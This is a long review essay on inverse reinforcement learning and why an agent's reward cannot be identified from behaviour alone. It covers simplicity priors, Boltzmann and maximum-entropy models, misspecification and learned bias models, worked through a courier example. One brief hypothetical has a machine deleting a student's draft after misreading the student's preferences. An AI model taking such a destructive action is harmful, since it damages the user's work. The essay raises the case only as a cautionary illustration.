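Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter can remove most of the ambiguity about a rational demonstrator's reward by watching the demonstrator in several well-chosen environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for several experts who maximize the same reward. Their behaviour can determine the reward up to an added constant if their environments differ enough, for instance in the friction or mass of the simulated robots they control.

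Both results require knowing that the demonstrators are optimizing. If road A closes and a rational courier takes B, the choice shows that B is at least as good as C. But a courier who always takes the worst open road would also take B if B were worse than C, and a courier who chooses alphabetically would take B whichever is better.

The same doubt applies to the gambles that Amin and Singh's method would offer. The courier's answers place B about nine tenths of the way from C to A only if the courier is rational. A courier who gives too much weight to small chances of a bad outcome could give the same answers even if B were only halfway between C and A.

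The proof of the first theorem also works for the general result. Suppose the planner can depend on the environment as well as the reward, and that it returns whatever the demonstrator does in each environment. This planner ignores the reward, so it fits the demonstrator's recorded behaviour under every reward, no matter how many environments the records cover.

Behaviour alone cannot separate a reward from its planner even if we assume that the planner follows the same rule in every environment, which is already a mild assumption about the demonstrator. An agent that perfectly maximizes R and an agent that perfectly minimizes −R each follow a single rule, and they behave identically in every possible environment.

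Even knowing an agent's complete algorithm may not be enough to determine its reward. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one of two buttons and switches to the other whenever an outsider presses a third. This is the agent's whole algorithm, but it is compatible with at least three plausible rewards. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button, and the outsider overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery would. Perhaps it wanted to press the second button all along, and the outsider frees it from a tiresome social obligation. Or perhaps the outsider changes which button it enjoys pressing, in which case the agent is rational throughout.

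### What a perfect prediction leaves out

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made much the same point informally in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to work out from the table, even roughly, what the person wants. He thought this problem was still wide open.

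Christiano points out that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for models in machine learning, is no use here, because a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine do what the person would have done. To do better, the machine needs a model of which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. That model is therefore, in his words, "the main affair". Data cannot select it, because the compatible pairs all predict the same behaviour, even though they differ completely in which actions they classify as mistakes.

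Christiano thinks IRL could still work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors may be good enough. He doubts this would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that listing all the ways people fall short of rationality would be any easier than writing a complete model of their behaviour.

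Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to the is-ought gap in moral philosophy, David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption. The demonstrator's behaviour corresponds to the "is" and the reward to the "ought".

The comparison is somewhat loose, because what a courier wants is arguably also a fact about the courier. It fits better when we ask what counts as a mistake. Suppose the courier often takes a slow road past a bakery and regrets it afterwards. The courier may be weak-willed, or may like the bakery and feel guilty about it, and we might not be able to tell which even from a complete description of the courier's behaviour. One commenter on Armstrong's post goes further, arguing that unless an agent was built from a planner and a reward, no decomposition is the true one, although some may be more useful than others.

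### But nobody believes in such planners

An obvious objection is that nobody seriously thinks the courier is trying to find the worst road. The commenter who doubted that any decomposition is the true one supports this objection by describing how they used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when they could have harmed themselves with it. This one choice seems enough to reject the zero reward and the reversed rewards. Armstrong replies that any particular reward is easy to reject, but that a huge number of others remain, and that excluding them would take nearly as much information as writing down the right reward by hand. The commenter answers that each such test removes a large class of bad rewards, and never accepts that a handful of simple constraints would be insufficient.

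I think the commenter is right that the degenerate pairs are easy to dismiss, and Armstrong is right that dismissing them requires an assumption about the planner. The knife example counts against the reversed reward only if the person in the kitchen chose sensibly. That is an excellent assumption, but the choice of a sandwich is not independent evidence for it. The theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary, but not that all such assumptions are equally good or that a good one is hard to find.

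Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Economists state their assumptions openly. Rawat and Rust explain that studies must assume that people are rational if they try to recover preferences, but not if they only summarize behaviour.

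The choice of assumption is harder when both planners are believable. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he has the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and both ways of judging are plausible.

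Most people would consider the matter settled if they watched Alice when she knew Bob's cards, but only because they assume she would then act on what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking instead at her decision procedure, to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would then need to know what the parts of that procedure represent, which is difficult when the procedure is in a human brain.

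A weak assumption can rule out some explanations and leave others. Kim and colleagues set a limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator may be, without modelling the planner. Their rewards are non-negative and add up to one, which excludes the zero reward. Suppose the limit for the courier who always takes A is 0.2. The anti-greedy reward becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5) on this scale, so the courier falls 0.5 short of the best available reward, which exceeds the limit. The greedy reward of (1, 0, 0) is within the limit, but so is a reward of one third for every route. The observer therefore still cannot tell a courier who cares only about A from one who has no preference among the routes.

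The remaining possibility is to get information about the planner from elsewhere. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, conclude from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a method must either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from data. Their method trains on behaviour whose rewards are already known, and learns to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. The demonstrators need not be rational, but new demonstrators must behave in the same way as those in the training data. To apply the method to the courier, an observer would need records of other couriers whose preferences were known, and some reason to think this courier turns preferences into routes as they do.

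## Does preferring the simplest explanation remove the ambiguity?

The theorem that any reward fits any behaviour is one of the "no-free-lunch" results, which show that a learner without prior assumptions has no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the same data. Learners usually get around such results by favouring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this works for most no-free-lunch results but not for this one, which concerns pairs of planners and rewards. They hold this even though a courier who wants to arrive quickly and mostly chooses well sounds like a simpler explanation than one who wants to arrive late and always fails.

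### What counts as simple

Everyday impressions of simplicity are unreliable. *Occam's Razor*, an essay on the principle that the simplest explanation is best, repeats Robert Heinlein's reply that the simplest explanation is always that the lady down the street is a witch and did it. This explanation is short only because the word "witch" leaves nearly everything unexplained.

Kolmogorov complexity, a stricter measure, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a full description of an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no much shorter program can print it.

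K(p, R) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs both a planner p and a reward R. An observer who favours simplicity can give each pair a prior weight of 2^(−K(p, R)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A pair's complexity differs between any two languages by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, while acknowledging that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

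### Short recipes for bad explanations

The argument starts from six basic operations. One applies a planner to a reward to get a policy. Another turns a policy into its indifferent planner, and a third turns a policy into the reward for following it. The other three combine a planner with the zero reward, combine a reward with the greedy planner, and reverse the signs of both parts of a planner-reward pair. Applying these operations in sequence turns any compatible pair into the degenerate ones.

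| Result | Recipe, starting from any compatible pair (p, R) |
|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Apply p to R; make the planner that always returns the resulting policy; attach the zero reward |
| Greedy planner, reward for following the policy | Apply p to R; make the reward that gives 1 for following the resulting policy; attach the greedy planner |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for following the policy | Follow the greedy recipe; reverse both signs |
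| Reversed planner, reversed reward | Reverse both signs of (p, R) |

A language is "c-reasonable" if none of these four recipes ever adds more than c bits to the length of the shortest program for a pair.

By Proposition 7, the first three pairs in the table are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair in such a language. Suppose that the simplest pair takes 1,000 bits and that c is 10. Applying the first recipe to that pair produces the indifferent pair, which therefore takes at most 1,010 bits. The indifferent pair also takes at least 1,000 bits, because it is compatible and no compatible pair is shorter. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

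Proposition 8 concerns the last row. If the true pair takes 1,200 bits to describe, its reversal takes at most 1,210. Reversing the signs again restores the original, so the reversal also takes at least 1,190 bits.

Both proofs are complete for a c-reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c, but they make a good case for it. Finding the action with the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison, and reversing a pair takes two changes of sign. Neither proposition establishes how far the true pair is from the simplest one.

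### What a few bits are worth

Under a weight of 2^(−K), a difference of c bits means odds of 2^c to 1. If the true pair were ten bits shorter than its reversal, the odds would be 1,024 to 1, and an observer comparing the two would be about 99.9 per cent sure of the true pair. An observer can therefore be nearly certain of one explanation even when the other is within c bits of it, so Proposition 8 alone does not make the two equally probable.

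Preferring the simplest explanation does not by itself remove the ambiguity, because which explanation is shortest depends on the language used to write them. For example, a courier might always take route A. One explanation is that the courier values routes A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0 and picks the highest value. Another is that the courier has the opposite preferences, valuing the routes at 0, 5 and 10, and picks the lowest. These explanations are equally long in a language whose names for maximum and minimum have the same length. In English, "lowest" is one letter shorter than "highest". If each letter takes eight bits and each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the explanation in which the courier always picks the worst route is favoured by 256 to 1.

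Even a small difference in probability between R and −R can determine what a machine does. If the observer gives probability q to R and 1 − q to −R, the expected reward is (2q − 1)R. A machine that maximizes this expected reward will maximize R when q is above one half and minimize R when q is below, so it behaves the same at odds of 2 to 1 as at odds of 1,024 to 1.

In ordinary learning, a poor choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because new observations can shift the odds against a false hypothesis by a factor much larger than 2^c. But observations never change the odds between compatible pairs, so if a quirk of the language favours the wrong sign, more data will not correct it.

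Proposition 7 allows an even wider range of relative probabilities. If the intended pair is the simplest and each degenerate pair is ten bits longer, the three degenerate pairs together have about 0.3 per cent of the intended pair's weight. If instead the intended pair is 100 bits longer than the simplest, each degenerate pair is at least 2^90 (about 10^27) times as probable as the intended pair. The proved results allow both cases, so the argument depends on how long the intended pair is.

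### Is the intended pair a long one?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that any "reasonable" pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is well above the minimum length. They give qualitative arguments for this but no proof. They note that a formal definition of a reasonable pair would probably solve the whole problem by itself.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues mainly that human biases take a great deal of information to describe. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair of planner and reward function has to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most prone to it. More generally, the pair implies how far the person's behavior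 falls short of optimal in every situation they might face. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail, because each implies the same shortfall at every step.

People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky's work on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If judgments of rationality depend on who makes them and when, a particular decomposition contains information about the judge that is not in the demonstrator's policy.

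This second argument is weaker than it looks, because disagreement may mean that many different pairs are acceptable, and their weights add up under the simplicity prior. A million acceptable pairs, each 20 bits longer than a degenerate pair, together have about the same weight as that one pair. But degenerate pairs also have variants, and nobody has counted either kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour. They call this indicative but not a proof.

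### Counting running time

Perhaps length is the wrong measure, because a short program can be very slow. In the greedy pair, for example, the planner finds the best action by checking the reward of every action, and each check runs the whole policy to see whether it would choose that action. With three routes, the policy runs three times.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two complexity measures that include running time. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the programs, and the other adds the running time itself. Running the policy three times instead of once adds only about 1.6 bits under the logarithmic measure. Under the other, it adds two million if the policy takes a million steps, which would be enough to rule out the greedy pair.

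The indifferent pair remains simple under both measures, because its planner ignores the reward and takes about as long to run as the policy. To keep the other two pairs simple as well, Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the reward's source code. A modified greedy planner can then recognise a reward of the form "1 if the policy chooses this action, otherwise 0", extract the policy and run it once. This result depends on the extra assumption about planners, and they only sketch the proof. Counting time does not help to distinguish the courier's reward from its opposite, because taking the minimum of (0, 5, 10) is as quick as taking the maximum of (10, 5, 0).

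Armstrong and Mindermann also reject some other fixes. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't exclude the zero reward, and limiting that of the planner alone doesn't exclude the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex does exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a hybrid could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner and zero reward in some states and the greedy pair in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that this hybrid may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler.

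### Could the intended pair be the simplest after all?

One critic of the paper accepts the recipes for degenerate pairs but disputes Conjecture 9, hypothesizing instead that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the person's policy. Every degenerate pair needs a program for the policy. If the shortest such program applies the intended planner to the intended reward, each degenerate pair contains the intended pair plus some extra code, which makes it slightly longer.

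When behaviour covers enough situations, its shortest description can include a goal. This doesn't happen for the courier in one city, because "take A" is shorter than any description of what the courier wants. But suppose the courier chooses among three routes in each of 1,000 cities and always takes the quickest. Listing the choices takes about 1,585 bits, while the much shorter "take the quickest route" reproduces them all, given the maps.

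Even then, the intended pair would be only slightly shorter than the degenerate ones. "Take the quickest route whatever the reward is", paired with the zero reward, is about as short as "take the route with the highest reward", paired with a reward for speed. By Proposition 7, the intended pair can be at most c bits shorter than each degenerate pair. If c were 1, the odds in favor of the intended pair over any one of them would be at most 2 to 1. The critic's hypothesis therefore makes simplicity a useful guide only if the recipes are fairly long, while Armstrong and Mindermann's argument depends on them being short.

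The critic also answers the arguments for the conjecture. Evidence that human biases are complicated does not prove the conjecture, because a pair can be very complex and still be the simplest one that works. A decomposition contains more information than the policy, but so does every other way of generating the policy, because there are many ways to generate it. The critic adds that physicists have not finished their search either, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is a poor guide to physics.

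Armstrong argues that the intended pair yields both the person's policy and a complicated function for how biased the person is in each situation, so its program must be long enough to produce both. He compares it to a compressed file of two pictures, which must be larger than a file of the first picture alone unless the second is easy to derive from the first. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* states that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy, so an observer needs information from another source.

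The disagreement is about how many more bits it takes to compute the biases once the policy is known. To estimate this, Armstrong supposes that n programs generate the policy and are no longer than the shortest program that also generates the biases. Picking out that shortest program then takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits if n is a million. Nobody has found a simple way to derive the biases, which he takes as evidence that n is large. The critic replies that this assumes what is in dispute. The conjecture is plausible but remains open, because nobody knows the shortest program for a human policy and so nobody can say whether it already contains a division into wants and mistakes.

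Armstrong also thinks the intended pair seems simpler to people than it is. People can read one another's wishes and errors with little effort, but a machine without that ability would need a program for it. According to *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a superintelligent machine could have every video feed and all of social science, predict people perfectly, and still conclude that they are fully rational, without being wrong. A human mind works like a language in which the intended pair has a short description. Such a language may well be the right one to use, but choosing it because it makes the intended pair short already includes a normative assumption.

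### Does the argument also defeat physics?

The critic's other objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events as the result of laws acting on initial conditions, and this decomposition also has degenerate versions. The initial state could be empty, with a "law" that lists everything that will ever happen, or it could contain all of history, with laws that do nothing. If such constructions show that simplicity cannot identify a person's preferences, they should also show that it cannot identify the laws of nature.

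*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* responds with the example of general relativity and a rival theory that makes identical predictions. Data will never change their relative probability, but this is harmless because both predict equally well. However, two rewards that predict the same behaviour can lead a machine to take opposite actions.

The formal results in favour of simplicity also mostly concern prediction. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* explains that they show a simple rule that fits past data well will probably fit new data too, but objects that Occam's razor is supposed to be about truth. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* agrees that algorithms built on this idea do not justify the razor as a guide to what we should believe. As Christiano argued, good predictions do not help us distinguish what someone wants from the mistakes they make.

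The critic points out that physicists want to know not only what will happen, but also what would have happened if, say, someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the "law" is just a list of events, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, which implies that posting the codes would have been harmless. So it matters which decomposition a physicist chooses.

Another reader, commenting on the critic's argument, identifies a difference that holds even if this point is correct. The same laws act on many different conditions throughout history, so a physicist can test a proposed law on one case after another. A person's planner acts on a single reward, which the observer never sees, and produces a single policy. To learn the planner in the same way, the observer would have to see what it does with other rewards.

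The critic applies the same objection to Proposition 8. Any theory can have a reversed twin whose changes cancel out, so if such twins made Occam's razor fail here, it would fail everywhere. In physics, the reversal is harmless because the two reversed parts stay together and cancel out. But a machine that learns from a demonstrator takes the reward out of the pair and maximizes it without the planner that cancelled the minus sign. This problem remains even if the intended pair is the simplest, because its reversal is still within c bits of it in complexity.

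The critic also suspects that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough, but for a different reason. A mature science of the mind might describe people as many interacting parts, with no obvious division into planner and reward. Someone would then have to decide which parts a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

### How much more information is needed?

Another reader suggests adding what people say about themselves. Someone who says they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more rational seems to describe their planner and their reward directly. Armstrong replies that this is still behaviour, and a machine has to determine whether the speaker is telling the truth. A courier who misreports every preference and one who reports them honestly could give the same answers.

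The amount of missing information may be small. Armstrong estimates that two bits would rule out the three degenerate pairs, though not the many other bad ones. At Armstrong's talk on the result, the researcher Daniel Filan asked about using a richer notion of preference, in which preferring something makes a person more inclined to choose it. That requirement would exclude the courier who always takes the worst road. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion was necessary, but said that the structural assumptions in his own example ruled out a huge number of possibilities and were still far from sufficient.

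He hoped the rest could come from psychology, which has already identified many biases, though the research is written in a form that machines could not yet use. A machine would need some assumptions before it could make sense of that research, and he guessed that these might be the hardest 2 per cent of the work.

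## Which assumptions about the demonstrator's rationality make the reward recoverable?

After perfect optimality, the most common assumption in IRL is Boltzmann rationality, which means the demonstrator chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value). When β is zero, every option is equally likely, and when β is large, the demonstrator almost always picks the best one. A negative β means the demonstrator favours worse options. In tasks with several steps, the value of an action is its expected return if the demonstrator acts optimally from then on.

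### From frequencies to rewards

The courier takes A on 60 per cent of mornings and B on 40 per cent. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the constant of proportionality, and taking logarithms gives

β(r_A − r_B) = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

The courier's behaviour determines the product of β and the difference in reward, but neither factor separately. If β is 1, A is better than B by 0.405. If β is 10, the courier is very sensitive to small differences, and A is better by only 0.0405. If β is −1, B is better by 0.405, and the courier tends to choose the worse route.

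Not knowing the size of a positive β does little harm, since changing it only rescales the reward. The sign matters much more. Assuming that β is positive means treating the routes the courier takes more often as better, which ranks the routes even though nobody has ranked the mornings.

The model is more informative when the demonstrator uses every option. Suppose a second courier takes A, B and C on 60, 30 and 10 per cent of mornings. Then β(r_A − r_B) is log 2, or 0.693, and β(r_B − r_C) is log 3, or 1.099. The ratio of these differences doesn't depend on β, so B's reward is about 61 per cent of the way from C's to A's whatever β is. Amin and Singh needed a series of gambles to learn this from a perfectly rational courier, whose choices would otherwise reveal only the best route. An imperfect courier's choices reveal more, provided the observer knows how the courier's mistakes depend on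 the differences in reward.

According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality will recover the correct ordering of policies if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. An algorithm that assumes optimality has no such guarantee, even if the demonstrator is optimal.

An observer can also measure β by adding a reward of known size. Suppose the first courier's employer pays an extra €1 for taking B, and the courier now takes B on 60 per cent of mornings. The log-odds of A over B fall from 0.405 to −0.405, so β is 0.811 per euro, and A's reward was originally 50 cents higher than B's. If the courier had taken B less often after the bonus, β would have been negative. The calculation relies on a fairly safe assumption about the courier's reward, which is that the courier wants the money.

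### The route never taken

The first courier never takes C, so the formula makes r_C minus infinity. A more cautious observer would allow that the courier may have avoided C by chance. After 1,000 mornings without C, the observer can be about 95 per cent confident that the courier takes it less than 0.3 per cent of the time. With β equal to 1, C's reward must then be at least 5.3 lower than A's, a gap 13 times the one between A and B. After 10,000 mornings without C, the minimum gap between A and C rises to 7.6.

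The inference is sound if the courier knows about C. If the courier has never heard of C, the observer's estimate of r_C keeps falling even if C is the best of the three. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about which options a person had can in some cases be catastrophic for IRL.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the observer chooses some features of the task and measures the demonstrator's feature counts. Many policies have the same counts, and the method selects the one with the highest entropy, or the most random, because it adds the least structure beyond what the counts require. That policy has the exponential form of the Boltzmann model, with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the features. To find the weights, the algorithm starts with a guess,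 computes the resulting policy, and adjusts the weights until the policy's feature counts match the demonstrator's.

Suppose the only feature is driving time, and routes A, B and C take 20, 30 and 40 minutes. The courier averages 24 minutes. Taking A on 80 per cent of mornings and C on the rest would give this average, but the most random policy that does so takes A on about 68 per cent of mornings, B on 24 per cent and C on 8 per cent. That policy corresponds to a reward of −0.106 per minute of driving.

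Driving time now determines C's reward, so the reward is finite. But the model wrongly predicts that the courier will take C on 8 per cent of mornings. If the courier cares about something other than time, such as a steep hill on C, no weight on time alone will describe the courier's preferences correctly.

The 2008 version maximised the entropy of whole courses of action, which includes randomness in the environment as well as in the demonstrator's choices. This biases the model towards risky behaviour in environments with chance events. A 2010 version counts only the randomness in the choices. In tasks with several steps, it also differs from the Boltzmann model by valuing each action on the assumption that the demonstrator will keep choosing at random later.

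Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes they held back for testing. This is good evidence that the model predicts drivers' routes, but weaker evidence that the reward it inferred matches what the drivers want.

### Is the courier making mistakes?

Researchers who use these exponential formulas disagree about why behaviour is random. In the Boltzmann model, the courier takes B by mistake. In maximum-entropy models, the demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy, as if variety had value in itself. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. In the economists' account, every choice is optimal, and the courier has reasons the observer cannot see.

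For a single choice, all three accounts give the same formula and fit the courier's 60/40 split equally well, but they differ on whether the courier should change. Suppose β is 1 and someone makes the courier use A every morning.

- If B was a mistake, the courier gains 0.4 × 0.405, or 0.162 per morning on average.
- If the courier had hidden reasons, B really was the better route on the mornings when the courier took it. Losing the option to take B costs log(1/0.6), or 0.511 per morning.

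The loss is also 0.511 if the courier values variety. An observer could therefore estimate r_A − r_B correctly and still give harmful advice. This courier's mornings are all alike, but an observer could seldom be sure that a real courier's mornings are.

### What economists fix in advance

Rawat and Rust describe the assumptions economists usually make when estimating dynamic discrete choice models. The hidden factors follow an extreme value distribution and are independent from one period to the next. The decision maker's beliefs about the outcomes of each action match the true probabilities, an assumption called rational expectations. The analyst usually also takes the discount factor as known.

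These assumptions still leave too many unknowns. With three actions in a state, the policy provides only two independent probabilities, because the three must add up to one, but there are three rewards to find. Economists therefore assume a value for the reward of one action in each state, which Rawat and Rust call the anchor action. The policy then determines the remaining rewards.

A wrong anchor can produce a wrong reward that fits perfectly. Consider again the two-state environment with a discount factor of 0.5. The true reward is 0 for either action in state 1 and 1 for either action in state 2. An economist who wrongly assumes that going to state 1 always earns 0 would get these estimates:

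| Move | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two rewards differ by potential shaping, so the model predicts the same behaviour under both. Suppose a barrier then sends anyone in state 2 back to state 1, whichever action they choose. Under the true reward, both actions in state 2 are equally good, and the model (with β = 1) predicts that the demonstrator will choose each half the time. Under the estimated reward, trying to stay in state 2 still earns 0.5 even though it fails, and the model predicts that the demonstrator will try it 62 per cent of the time.

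Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction online. Readers can always stop, and it is reasonable to set the reward for stopping at zero because nothing in the story follows from that choice. In tennis, the reward is known but the players' beliefs are not, so Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that a server wants to win the game, which let them estimate how professional players believed serve direction affected their chances. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors.

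These studies recover part of the planner, such as beliefs or patience, but each can do so only because it holds the rest of the planner or the reward fixed. Rational expectations is a particularly strong assumption for the courier, because it rules out the courier avoiding C out of a mistaken belief that C is slow.

### How wrong can the model be?

Nobody expects any of these models to describe people exactly, so it matters how far actual behavior can depart from them before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate (2022) work this out for the standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming unlimited data.

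The optimality model assumes that the demonstrator never makes mistakes. If a courier who prefers A takes B by mistake one morning in a thousand, an observer who assumes the courier is optimal must conclude that A and B are equally good.

The Boltzmann model finds the best policy whenever the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. Recovering the whole ordering of policies has a stricter requirement. The model must be exactly right except for the value of β, and the demonstrator's true β must be positive and the same in every state. A courier who chooses more carefully at some junctions than at others doesn't meet this requirement.

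The second courier takes A, B and C on 60, 30 and 10 per cent of mornings. Suppose these percentages depend only on how the routes rank, not on how much their rewards differ. If the true rewards are (10, 9, 0), the observer correctly infers that A is best but places B 61 per cent of the way from C to A instead of 90. A machine using the inferred reward would therefore choose an 80 per cent chance of A, with C otherwise, over a guaranteed B, even though the gamble is worth 8 and B is worth 9.

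An observer can also infer the wrong reward by assuming the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Suppose a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 is indifferent between a reward of 10 now and another reward one step later. The later reward must be 20. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would put it at about 11 and conclude that the two rewards are nearly equal. Skalse and Abate prove that almost no natural behavioural model guarantees that the inferred reward has even the right optimal policies when either quantity is wrong. They find this surprising for the discount factor, which researchers tend to choose somewhat arbitrarily.

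Their 2022 results count even a tiny difference in the ordering of policies as a failure. They acknowledge that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct reward, and their 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, measures the size of the error. To compare two rewards, it removes differences that don't affect the ordering of policies, such as shaping and scale, and takes half the distance between the results. This measure is 0 when the rewards order policies identically and 1 when they are exactly opposite. They conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

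This can happen when a demonstrator's choices are nearly even. If a courier takes routes A, B and C on 33.4, 33.3 and 33.3 per cent of mornings, A is the best route under the Boltzmann model and the other two are equal. If the figures are 33.2, 33.4 and 33.4, A is the worst route and the other two are equal. The two inferred rewards are at distance 1, although the courier's behaviour differs on only one morning in 500.

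The error is harmless if β is large, because a courier who then chooses almost evenly among routes hardly cares which one to take. But a clumsy courier with a very small β would choose almost evenly even among routes of very different value, and we cannot tell from the record which kind of courier this is.

### Modelling particular biases

Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as noise that becomes rarer as the stakes rise. But many human errors are systematic, and under this model someone who makes the same serious mistake every day appears to prefer the outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman showing that repeated mistakes can mislead an observer in this way. Evans and colleagues instead listed specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, and used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's biases and preferences together.

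Hyperbolic discounting describes people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but who take the $100 when the choice is between today and tomorrow. This happens if, for example, they divide each amount by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the delay in days. Today's $100 beats tomorrow's $110, which is worth $91.70 to them. When both are delayed by another 30 days, they are worth $14.30 and $15.30, so the order reverses. With an ordinary discount factor, adding the same delay to both would never change the order.

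Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulate two kinds of hyperbolic discounter who set out for a large reward with a smaller one near the path. The "naive" kind doesn't foresee the temptation and stops at the smaller reward. The "sophisticated" kind foresees it and takes a longer, more dangerous route. An observer who assumed rationality might conclude that the naive agent likes the smaller reward best and that the sophisticated agent wants to avoid it, although both have the same preferences.

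A bias model can correct such errors, but only if it is the right one. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but an observer who knew only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine that drew this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

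A known bias can even make a reward easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their choice gives no information about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows an observer which one they prefer, but only if the observer knows they are an optimist.

### Learning the planner from data

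Because nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the demonstrator's planner. The theorem that any reward fits any behaviour shows that this is impossible without assumptions, so they assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two further assumptions.

In the first version, the observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some of the tasks. A network learns the planner from those tasks, and the algorithm then searches for the rewards that best explain the demonstrator's behaviour in the other tasks. In the second version, the observer knows none of the rewards, but the demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and the algorithm then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

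The tasks were random mazes on a 14-by-14 grid with rewards on seven squares. The twelve simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each of these six. Each learning method received 8,000 demonstrations, and in the first version 7,000 of these came with known rewards. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for each inferred reward and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward the resulting policy earned. The table shows the averages.

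| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes an optimal demonstrator | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network learns the planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network learns both, without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
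| Exact calculation assumes a near-optimal demonstrator | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average. Most of the advantage over assuming optimality came from the noisy demonstrators. For the noiseless demonstrators, five of whom were biased, assuming optimality did about as well as learning. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a machine can do well in these mazes once it knows which square is best, and even a biased demonstrator usually reaches that square. The test is therefore a rather weak check on whether the method has recovered the whole reward.

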